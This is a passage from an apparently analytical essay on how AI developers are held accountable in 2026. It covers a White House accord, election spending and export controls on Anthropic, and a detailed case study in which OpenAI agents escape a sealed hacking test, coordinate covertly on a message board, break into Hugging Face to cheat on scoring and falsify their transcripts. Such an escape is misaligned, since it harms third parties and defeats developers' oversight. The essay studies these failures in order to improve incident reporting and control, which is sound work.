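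| **Who examines** | The NSA and other agencies | The company's own team, an auditor it hires, and its board |
| **Standard** | Classified threshold | Minimum internal standards, due January 31, 2027 |
| **Open to the public** | The order, but not the framework that implements it | The accord, but with no promise to publish the reports |
| **Penalty** | None | None |

The June order provides a more independent examiner, but the public can't see the standard. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration finished the detailed framework by its August 1 deadline but refused to disclose the contents or who had seen them. Altman had reportedly seen a draft by late July, so the companies knew more than voters about the terms on which the government would examine their models.

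In September, 28 organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepted that some details might have to stay secret. But it argued that sharing the terms with only the largest companies could disadvantage smaller laboratories, and that Congress needed to see the framework before writing its own rules.

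### What happened to the 2023 promises

The accord followed a similar one from 2023, when President Biden persuaded leading AI companies to promise, among other things, internal and external security testing, information sharing, and tools for identifying AI-generated content. Sixteen companies had signed by 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

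The companies scored 52% on average, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. They did worst on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on that commitment.

A company that scored zero may have had good security and not disclosed it. But a promise does little for accountability if outsiders can't check whether the company kept it. The new accord has the same weakness. The scores also don't measure how much the promises changed companies' behavior, since companies might have done some of this work anyway.

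A voluntary promise can also weaken when the government changes. After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their commitments to Biden. Only some explicitly said they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection AI said its commitments remained, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

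### Money and votes in November 2026

AI companies and their backers spent heavily on the midterm elections to influence who would write the rules for AI. Of the two main funding networks, Leading the Future supports light federal regulation and Public First supports stricter oversight. The amounts raised come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, published before election day, and the results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

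| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Main backers** | OpenAI president Greg Brockman; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half the money raised; other advocates of AI safety |
| **Raised** | $125 million | $80 million |
| **Spent on the midterms** | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| **Candidates elected to Congress** | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

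Leading the Future has a better win rate than Public First, but it supported many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won without its help. Its clearest success came in June, when Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost his primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. In South Carolina, a strongly Republican state, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost.

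Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million opposing two congressional candidates, both of whom lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

Political spending did not reliably win politicians' agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI regulation. But donors also gain access to politicians, which they can use to delay or weaken a bill. Anthropic's donations raise the same problem as Brockman's. A company that helps elect the legislators who will later question it has some influence over them, even if it is asking for stricter rules.

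OpenAI employees objected so strongly after the Bores race that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Public opinion was also moving against the industry. The two big networks put $50.7 million into primaries and then largely stopped. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) takes these figures from an analysis by The Intercept, which linked the retreat to public opinion of data centres and AI.

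Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Two-thirds told NBC's pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. These results are hard for developers to interpret, because the 56% includes people worried about electricity bills as well as people worried about rogue agents, and votes don't show which concern motivated them.

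The Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that Senator Ed Markey joked that his party would have to plant new forests to print all its subpoenas. Hawley will lose his chairmanship in January, so a Democrat will decide whether to continue his inquiry into OpenAI. It is also unclear who will lead the work on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

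### Blacklists and export controls

Governments can also pressure a developer without passing a law, because they buy AI systems and control what companies may sell abroad. In 2026 the Trump administration used both powers against Anthropic.

The first dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump demanded that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products, and called the company "radical left" and "woke". The government also put Anthropic on a national security blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). By June the matter was in court. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that officials generally need a warrant to collect private data about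 Americans directly, but can often acquire it in other ways. Officials could learn much more from such data if a model read it in bulk.

The second dispute came after June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against hacking. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreigners, wherever they lived, access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. It said the government had found a way around one of Fable's safeguards, and that this method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

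Accounts of Lutnick's reasons differ. The Straits Times reported that he feared military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, in Business Standard, reported that he cited laws about such uses but gave no basis for the restrictions. He seems to have named a general danger without presenting evidence that it applied to these models. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that an unnamed official told Fox Business the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust.

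Export specialists also doubted that Lutnick had the authority, because people use these models remotely and the export regulations do not control remote access. By June 27 the administration had partly lifted the ban and was deciding which companies could use the models. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reported that OpenAI agreed to let officials screen the users of its new model. Ten days before the ban, Trump had signed an order that ruled out compulsory licensing.

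Whether this was accountability or coercion depends partly on the order of events. Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which consequences come last, but Anthropic received the penalty first. Its technical staff then met officials almost every day, so the company got a hearing, but it could not have known in advance what standard it had to meet. According to a person close to the company, the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

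The administration can reply that it had to act quickly. If Fable 5 was dangerous, each extra day of access would have helped an attacker, as would a public explanation of how to bypass the safeguard. Anthropic itself had warned about Mythos's hacking ability. These are good reasons for an emergency order, but they don't explain why the government had no published procedure for issuing one. Bailey (2026) called the episode "vibe policymaking" in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, and argued that the country has no reliable way to measure the risks of frontier AI, no agreed process for acting on them, and no institution built to do either.

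The blacklist looks more like coercion than accountability. Anthropic had openly refused to change its terms, so nobody needed an inquiry to find out what it had done. The penalty served mainly to make the company change its mind, which Bovens would call control. Other developers could also conclude that safety limits are risky if the president dislikes them. Still, a government, like any customer, may refuse to buy a product whose terms it dislikes, and elected officials can reasonably object to a private company deciding what the military can do.

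The National's *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* (2026) reported speculation that the export controls were also a disguised punishment. There is no proof of this, but the secrecy of the process makes it hard for the government to disprove.

A president can also use informal pressure to protect an executive. In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. The directors reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied them directly, according to Lau and colleagues. Nvidia signed the accord, which relies on independent directors to ensure the company fixes its problems.

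### People without a vote

The export controls affected many people who had no say in them. Canadians lost access to the models (Schneider, 2026, *Emergency Pod*), and Anthropic employees on American work visas could not use them. Foreign customers could complain to their governments or switch to another supplier, but they could not vote against the president who had approved the policy. Trump's list of groups for the task force to consult names consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, but does not mention anyone abroad.

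A model can harm people whose governments have little influence over its developer. Almost all of the world's population lives outside the United States, and an AI agent can break into a computer in any country. The European Union has some influence because developers want to sell there and must obey its AI Act to do so. A small, poor country has no such influence. Its government can protest, but a developer could leave that market and lose little revenue.

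The best defence of political accountability is that some decisions have no technical answer. An evaluator can measure how well a model hacks, but can't determine how much risk is worth taking to stay ahead of China. Trump said in July that his administration was looking at controls but did not want restrictions that would put the country second. Others would accept a slower pace for more safety. Finer's reply to Friedrich applies here, since experts have no special right to decide what the public interest is. Voters can remove a president who makes the wrong choice, but not Anthropic's trustees or the staff of METR.

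This argument works only if voters can find out what their representatives decided. It therefore supports a public law, debated in Congress, much better than it supports a secret framework or an agreement between a president and six companies. It also can't justify imposing risks on foreigners who never had a vote.

A federal law will be difficult to pass even after the Democrats' victory. They are four votes short of the 60 they need to end a filibuster in the Senate, and members disagree about whether the law should override the states' rules. If Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. In the Senate that means 67 votes, including at least 11 from Republicans.

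## One incident followed through every forum

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. To measure the models' full ability, the company had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products and relied on a sealed test environment to contain the agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents turned a shared internal service into a message board, found a way onto the internet and searched other companies' computers for the answers to their test.

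Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that independent investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board between July 8 and 13, of which about 700 took part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. There are no reports of physical injury or damage.

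### Timeline

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents on the internal service |
| May 13 | Agents take over two Hugging Face user accounts and send unusual files to its servers |
| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet; an internal team notices such activity around this time |
| July 4–8 | Agents crash the service; OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing; agents get out again |
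| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI agent |
| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to its agents, and it connects them to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses that its models entered three organisations' systems |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its full report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |
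| September 18 | California's governor orders proposals for a stricter law |
| October 14 | Euronews reports that the European Commission has sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| November 16 | California's attorney general sues OpenAI |
| November 18 | California publishes its proposals |

The entry for May 13 comes from Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that he told Reuters OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had caught the May activity. There is no evidence that the May attempt got any further. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event, but the researchers thought the probing went beyond what OpenAI's report described.

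OpenAI found out about its role almost by accident. While investigating its own systems, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts this from a talk the company gave in August.

### Who knew what, and when

| Forum | Right to be told | When it learned | What it could ask | Consequence by early December |
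|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's managers | Yes, as supervisors | One team in late May; the wider significance on July 19–20 | Anything | Training pauses, new rules for monitoring and stopping tests |
| OpenAI's directors | Oversight powers; no published deadline for incidents | Not public | Anything within their remit | None publicly attributed to them |
| California's emergency office (Cal OES) | Doubtful | From public disclosures, if not from a report | Nothing it could compel | None from the office itself |
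| European Commission | Disputed | By July 21 | Documents and explanations, with fines available from August 2 | Requests for information; no announced finding or penalty |
| Courts | No | When somebody sues | Documents and sworn testimony | California's lawsuit is pending |
| Other developers | No | July 21 | Nothing | Anthropic searched its own test records |
| METR and Redwood | No, OpenAI invited them | After the disclosure | What OpenAI agreed to show | Published findings |
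| Customers and investors | Only under their contracts | July 21, unless told privately | Whatever their contracts allow | No visible loss of business |
| Legislators | No | July 21 | Questions, backed by subpoenas in Congress | Letters and proposed laws |
| UN scientific panel | No | From public reports | Nothing it could compel | A brief on the risk |

### The warning that stayed with one team

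Most of the other forums depended on OpenAI's managers, because for two months nobody else had enough information to see the pattern. The team that noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May did not get that information to the managers who handled the outage in July, who therefore treated it as a security fault in one service. Their repair also happened to delete the agents' messages.

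The team's silence would probably have mattered less with better monitoring. OpenAI later ran its current monitoring system on records from the incident and found that it would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also found that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company produced both results itself and with hindsight, but they suggest that it already had much of what it needed.

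OpenAI has since made this monitoring compulsory for training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It is also writing clearer rules on when staff must pass on a concern, which teams must respond, and who can approve a restart. Its August account of the incident doesn't mention its board of directors. The directors may have been closely involved, but outsiders can't tell whether they questioned the managers or received the same explanation as the public.

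### Why the EU's duty to report is uncertain

At the end of July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before going public, according to a wire story carried by Euronext. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on July 20 and announced it the next day, so it must have told the Commission within about a day. A Commission spokesman confirmed the notification on July 23 and praised the "good collaboration", according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*.

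It is less clear that OpenAI had to report anything. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report "serious incidents". In LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) explains that legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular purpose, before they added rules for general-purpose models, and never adapted it. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

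- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure, and no public evidence points to a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. That leaves harm to property, which here seems to mean physical objects. The agents stole data and forced a company to repair its systems, but they didn't physically break anything. Read literally, the definition would exclude this attack and even a much costlier one with purely digital effects.

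The Commission has tried to close this gap. Its guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, and give the example of a model copying itself out of a secure environment. Herbosch infers that the model can be the attacker as well as the target, and finds this reading persuasive because the duty exists to keep regulators informed about large risks. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, contains wording similar to the guidelines. But neither document binds a court, and a judge might hesitate to uphold a fine that depends on reading "property" so broadly.

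A second obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules for this reason. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but legislators did not specify what happens when a model escapes a supposedly sealed test and creates those conditions itself. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that a Commission official argued the act can apply if an escaped model affects the EU market.

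Herbosch finds a way around the exemption in this case. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on July 9, two days before the break-in. If Sol's role brings the incident within the act, the report must also cover the unreleased model, because a report that left out the main model in the attack would be of little use. This argument works only because Sol happened to be released before the break-in, and it would fail for an incident that involved only unreleased models.

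OpenAI's other choices suggest that it reads the duty narrowly. In May its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI said it could not confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws. It sent the Commission no formal report, a spokesman told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

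Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which agents used a German wiki as a message board. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it either. But ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) says that when journalists asked about the wiki on September 7, the Commission's spokesman said he could confirm an incident report from OpenAI. He may have meant the earlier report on Hugging Face.

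By October the collaboration had become more formal. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient and sent requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Hardwareluxx noted that the Commission can send either a simple request or one by formal decision, and that the public did not know which kind these were. The AI Office's questions included whether the companies run models in environments the models can't break out of. The EU's scientific panel had held a special meeting on loss of control on October 9, according to the European Commission. The Commission could therefore follow up the first report, even though its right to receive it was doubtful, whereas the Californian office could not.

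### Would California's law have required a report?

Only one of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 could apply here, the one about a model that deceives its developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the attack with each part of that definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought it could be argued that the agents had used deception and that the test was not designed to provoke it, since OpenAI was measuring hacking ability. They doubted that the attack showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the losses were limited and nobody was hurt.

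The case for a report has become stronger since then. At the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Some are now known to have falsified their own transcripts, which looks much more like deception. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control, so it would struggle to argue that the attack revealed nothing new about catastrophic risk. But SB 53 covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and OpenAI has not published the amount for the main model. AEI's *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company* concludes, without these qualifications, that none of the three state laws would have required a report.

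California keeps these reports confidential, so it is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed one anyway. A developer has to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. Arnold and Llerena list what else officials would need to know, including how the company detected the breach, whether it had seen similar events before, and under what conditions it would restart its tests. OpenAI answered many of these questions in a report it published voluntarily in August.

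### When has a company discovered an incident?

SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, but the law does not define discovery. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone report that an internal team spotted agents on the internet in late May. If that was already a reportable incident, and if one team's knowledge counts as the company's, the deadline was around June 10. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, when it linked its agents to Hugging Face, the deadline was August 4.

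OpenAI has a good argument for the later date. As far as it knew in May, its agents had escaped their controls but had not harmed anyone, and an escape alone is usually not reportable. The argument is weaker as a matter of policy, because a deadline that starts only when a company understands what happened gives it little reason to find out quickly. The "reasonable belief" test in New York and Illinois would probably not have helped much, because different people at OpenAI held different pieces of the evidence and nobody had enough to form that belief.

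LawAI recommends requiring developers to report a model's escape from their controls when it happens, whether or not it causes harm. It also recommends requiring them to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company could not benefit from failing to look. Under such a law, California might have received a report in June, a month before the attack. Officials might well have missed its significance too, but they could have asked what else the agents had done.

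### Forums that had no right to an answer

Hugging Face was the first to tell the authorities, reporting the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face could still sue for negligence, which doesn't require malice. But Nvidia, which has since bought Hugging Face, sells chips to OpenAI and so has a commercial reason to avoid a dispute.

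LawAI thinks prosecutors could plausibly bring a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, but courts would first have to decide how to establish intent when no human directed the attack. California's lawsuit over nuisance and unfair competition avoids that question.

Outside experts don't fully agree with OpenAI about why the agents attacked. *Deviant Machines* (2026) compares three explanations. Hugging Face's investigators concluded that the agents expected to find the test's answers on its servers and wanted to cheat. METR found that most agents joined out of curiosity about the scoring program, which they hoped to trick. OpenAI reports that most agents already had the right answer but wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had found it.

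In all three accounts, the agents were trying to get a better score by forbidden means. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers have known about this kind of cheating for at least a decade. A court could therefore find that some form of cheating was foreseeable, even if nobody predicted an attack on this scale.

Researchers without access to OpenAI found several of the other incidents. Four of these researchers traced 14,666 edits on the German wiki to 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had published them. OpenAI did not have to answer these researchers, so they were not a forum in Bovens's sense, but they gave journalists and regulators questions to ask.

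The news led other developers to check their own tests for the same fault. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' live systems. Meta also disclosed a case. No regulator is known to have ordered these searches. SB 53 doesn't authorise Cal OES to share incident reports with developers exposed to the same problem, so California could not have warned the other companies confidentially.

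Customers and investors had less reason to react. OpenAI said the attack had not affected its customers' data or its products, so the usual contract clauses on data breaches probably did not apply. The company was considering going public, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, but had not yet published a prospectus.

Politicians could try to change the rules, though they could not demand a report. On September 18 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to propose a wider definition of a reportable incident and to reconsider some measures from SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed, including outside audits and a way to shut models down (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

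Two months later, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the results, which are still only recommendations. Under them, the state would set minimum standards itself, require independent testing during training as well as after release, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. In Europe, legislators and lawyers were debating whether the AI Act should cover models in testing (MLex, 2026), while the US federal government settled for the voluntary White House Accord.

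The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses research for governments but can't investigate companies. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites the panel's published brief on AI agents and the risk of losing human control. Such a brief may be one of the few expert assessments available to governments that have no regulator with access to OpenAI, but the panel depends on what companies and investigators choose to publish.

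### Two slower disclosures

Hugging Face heard from OpenAI nine days after the break-in began. Two public bodies waited much longer to hear about smaller incidents.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* cites a September 25 article in The Record about growing doubts that the agent had hacked the portal. The government nevertheless treated it as a breach. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI has not said whether it told the European AI Office, according to Herbosch.

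The other case involved Anthropic, whose model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The police marked the tip as spam, so it did little damage. They learned where it came from about two months later and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. In October Anthropic published the results of a wider review of such actions, some of them on government websites, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

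Hugging Face had noticed the attack and announced it publicly, so OpenAI could compare the announcement with what it found in its own systems. The Philadelphia police had no reason to suspect an AI model, so they depended entirely on Anthropic to find the mistake and admit it. The state frontier AI laws would not have shortened the wait, because they require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, not to the organisation harmed, and a false tip that hurts nobody would not qualify as such an incident.

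### Many questions, one source

The forums overlapped a great deal after July 21. The Commission, California's attorney general and members of Congress all asked how OpenAI had contained its agents and why it had reacted so late. The forums had hardly overlapped before Hugging Face's announcement because the early warnings had stayed inside OpenAI. The later inquiries still rely heavily on OpenAI's own records. The main independent evidence is Hugging Face's data and the traces that agents left on public websites.

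The victims had the weakest claim to information of all the groups affected. Hugging Face, the Australian government and the Philadelphia police had no part in the tests, and none of the frontier AI laws discussed here gave them a right to be told the results. Cal OES may have received nothing either, although California created its reporting scheme for dangerous incidents involving AI models.

The developers made the clearest changes in behaviour. OpenAI paused training and Anthropic searched its records before the Commission sent its first formal questions or California opened its investigation. Official sanctions can't have caused these changes directly, though the companies may have expected trouble and acted to limit it. Publicity probably mattered more in those first weeks, and it began because the victim was able to detect the attack and willing to announce it.

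## How answering to several audiences can distort decisions

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had to explain itself to regulators, legislators, outside researchers and journalists at once. Scrutiny usually makes an organisation more careful, but it can also lead people to choose the option that is easiest to defend, even when they think another would be better. The classic case in public administration is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board.

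### The Challenger launch

Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the rocket motors, had recommended against launching because of the cold. Managers at Thiokol and at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center went ahead anyway.

Romzek and Dubnick trace the Challenger accident partly to NASA's efforts to satisfy its overseers. In the 1960s, NASA relied heavily on its engineers' judgement. The shuttle programme also had to satisfy Congress about costs and schedules, and NASA's engineers spent more time supervising contractors and doing paperwork. These demands were legitimate, but Romzek and Dubnick argue that political and bureaucratic accountability distracted NASA from professional accountability, which had been its strength. They thought the reforms after the accident continued this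 trend.

Their case study covers one agency, and the official inquiry supports parts of it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference on the eve of the launch. At Marshall, the head of quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw the development of the shuttle's hardware. In 1983 NASA had stopped requiring its project offices to report flight safety problems to the managers of the whole shuttle programme. The joints in question had shown only one O-ring problem in the first nine flights, but more than half of the next sixteen flights had some damage or leakage, and nobody analysed the trend.

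The sociologist Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, accepts that both kinds of pressure grew, but concludes that managers followed the safety rules and made a mistake, contrary to the popular story that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule. Her sources included more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors. For years, engineers and managers had examined each damaged booster, found a local cause, fixed it and declared the remaining risk acceptable. Damage that had once alarmed them came to seem normal, a process she calls the normalization of deviance.

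On the eve of the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers rushed to finish before midnight, when expensive preparations would begin. They divided the charts among themselves and sent them off without checking them together. NASA's managers found errors that contradicted the engineers' argument, so the warning did not meet NASA's standard of rigorous quantitative proof. Vaughan traces this standard to the engineering culture of the 1960s, which means that a professional norm helped to defeat the engineers' warning. After the accident, two investigators who weren't engineers plotted temperature against damage for every launch, using data the engineers already had, and found a clear link.

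*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall center, further defends the managers, arguing that they had studied the joints carefully and sincerely believed them safe because successful test firings outweighed the bad results from some pressure tests. But George Hardy, who had managed the booster project, later said that the tests had been too few and too mild, and that Marshall had cut back on testing separate components to save money. This fits Romzek and Dubnick's argument, although the damage came before the launch decision, when pressure over costs deprived the engineers of evidence they later needed.

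The NASA accident suggests that several demands can each be reasonable and still combine badly. The schedule left too little time for tests, following every rule gave people false confidence, and the demand for numbers excluded an experienced engineer's hunch. But one accident can't prove that NASA would have been safer if it had deferred more to its engineers. Engineers had much more freedom in 1967, when three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test.

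OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake in July, when they treated the agents' escape as a fault in one service, fixed it and resumed testing. No public evidence shows that pressure from any outside audience caused this.

### Five meanings of one word

Audiences may also disagree about what accountability is. Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, separates five meanings, each of which suggests a different question about an organisation:

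- **Transparency:** did it reveal the facts about its performance?
- **Liability:** did it face consequences for that performance?
- **Controllability:** did it do what those in charge of it wanted?
- **Responsibility:** did it follow the rules?
- **Responsiveness:** did it meet the needs or demands of the people it serves?

An organisation that tries to satisfy all five can end up doing its job badly. Koppell calls this "multiple accountabilities disorder". He studied the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which administers the internet's address directory, when it was about four years old. He attributes part of its leaders' difficulties to conflicting expectations of the organisation.

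*ICANN Inc* makes nearly the opposite diagnosis. Private corporations normally answer to members or shareholders, to customers who can go elsewhere, or to regulators and courts. The paper argues that ICANN answered to none of these. ICANN had responded to complaints by adding opportunities for public comment and review. An organisation can therefore face many dissatisfied audiences, none of which can compel it to act.

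A narrower definition of accountability removes some of the disorder. For Bovens, transparency is only a precondition for accountability, and a company that ignores a popular demand may still have given a full account of itself. But the definition doesn't settle every conflict. When Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance, it followed its own rules and defied the president's wishes, and no explanation could have satisfied both.

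### A judge who sees only the decision

Even a single audience can distort decisions if it knows too little. Gersen and Stephenson (2014) show this in *Over-Accountability* with the example of a US Secretary of Transportation deciding whether to require rear-facing cameras in all new cars.

Suppose the cameras are worth their cost in half of all cases. Half of all secretaries serve the car industry and never require the cameras, while the other half want what is best for the public. The secretary knows whether the cameras are worth their cost, but the president sees only the decision. The table shows what happens in 100 cases.

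| Secretary | Cameras worthwhile (50 cases) | Cameras not worthwhile (50 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Serves the industry | 25 wrong refusals | 25 right refusals |
| Public-spirited, ignores reputation | 25 right requirements | 25 right refusals |
| Public-spirited, protects reputation | 25 right requirements | 25 wrong requirements |

If the public-spirited secretaries ignore their reputations, the government makes the right choice in 75 cases. But the president will notice that only public-spirited secretaries require cameras. Of the 75 refusals, 50 come from secretaries who serve the industry, so the president will see only a one-third chance that a secretary who refuses is public-spirited. A public-spirited secretary who badly wants to keep her job will therefore require the cameras even when she knows they are a waste of money. If all the public-spirited secretaries do this, the government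 is right in only 50 cases.

This result depends on the assumption that a secretary who serves the industry never changes her behaviour. If fear of dismissal made her require cameras when they were needed, accountability would also do some good. The incentive can also be weak. In another of Gersen and Stephenson's examples, voters initially think there is a 50% chance that a politician is an expert. They raise that estimate to about 52% if the politician chooses the popular policy and lower it to about 47% otherwise. Only a politician who cares a lot about reputation would choose a worse policy for such a small gain.

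The two scholars describe five distortions of this kind:

- **Pandering:** choosing the popular policy against one's own judgement.
- **Posturing:** taking bold action to look capable when a conventional choice would be better.
- **Persistence:** keeping to an earlier decision after the evidence has changed.
- **Populism:** harming an unpopular group more than even the public thinks right.
- **Political correctness:** favouring a sympathetic group more than the public thinks right.

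Fear of blame was one reason Israeli regulators persisted in tolerating a harmful banking scheme. For eleven years before a crash in 1983, banks pushed up the price of their own shares while regulators looked on. Schwartz and Sulitzeanu-Kenan recount in *Managerial Values and Accountability Pressures* that officials came to see the scheme as harmful, but by then so many people owned shares that stopping it would have been very unpopular. A senior official at the central bank wrote that slowing the price rises might bring on an avalanche, and that it was undesirable for the bank to take the blame. Regulators had also thought the scheme useful to the economy.

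The camera example also applies to a safety committee at an AI company. Suppose half of these committees approve every model, and outsiders can see delays but not the risks behind them. Delaying a model then proves a committee's independence, which gives even a conscientious committee a reason to delay a safe model. This supports the warning by Rosenbacke and colleagues that a high number of stops doesn't prove that a company is careful. Investors who treat each delay as a sign of weakness would push the committee toward approval.

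Gersen and Stephenson suggest giving some decisions to people who are less exposed to such judgements, or adding an overseer who can correct the distortion. They warn that an overseer can also make the distortion worse. For an AI company, letting the overseer read the committee's evidence and reasons would probably help most, because then nobody would have to judge the committee's independence from the delay alone.

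### Judging the method or the result

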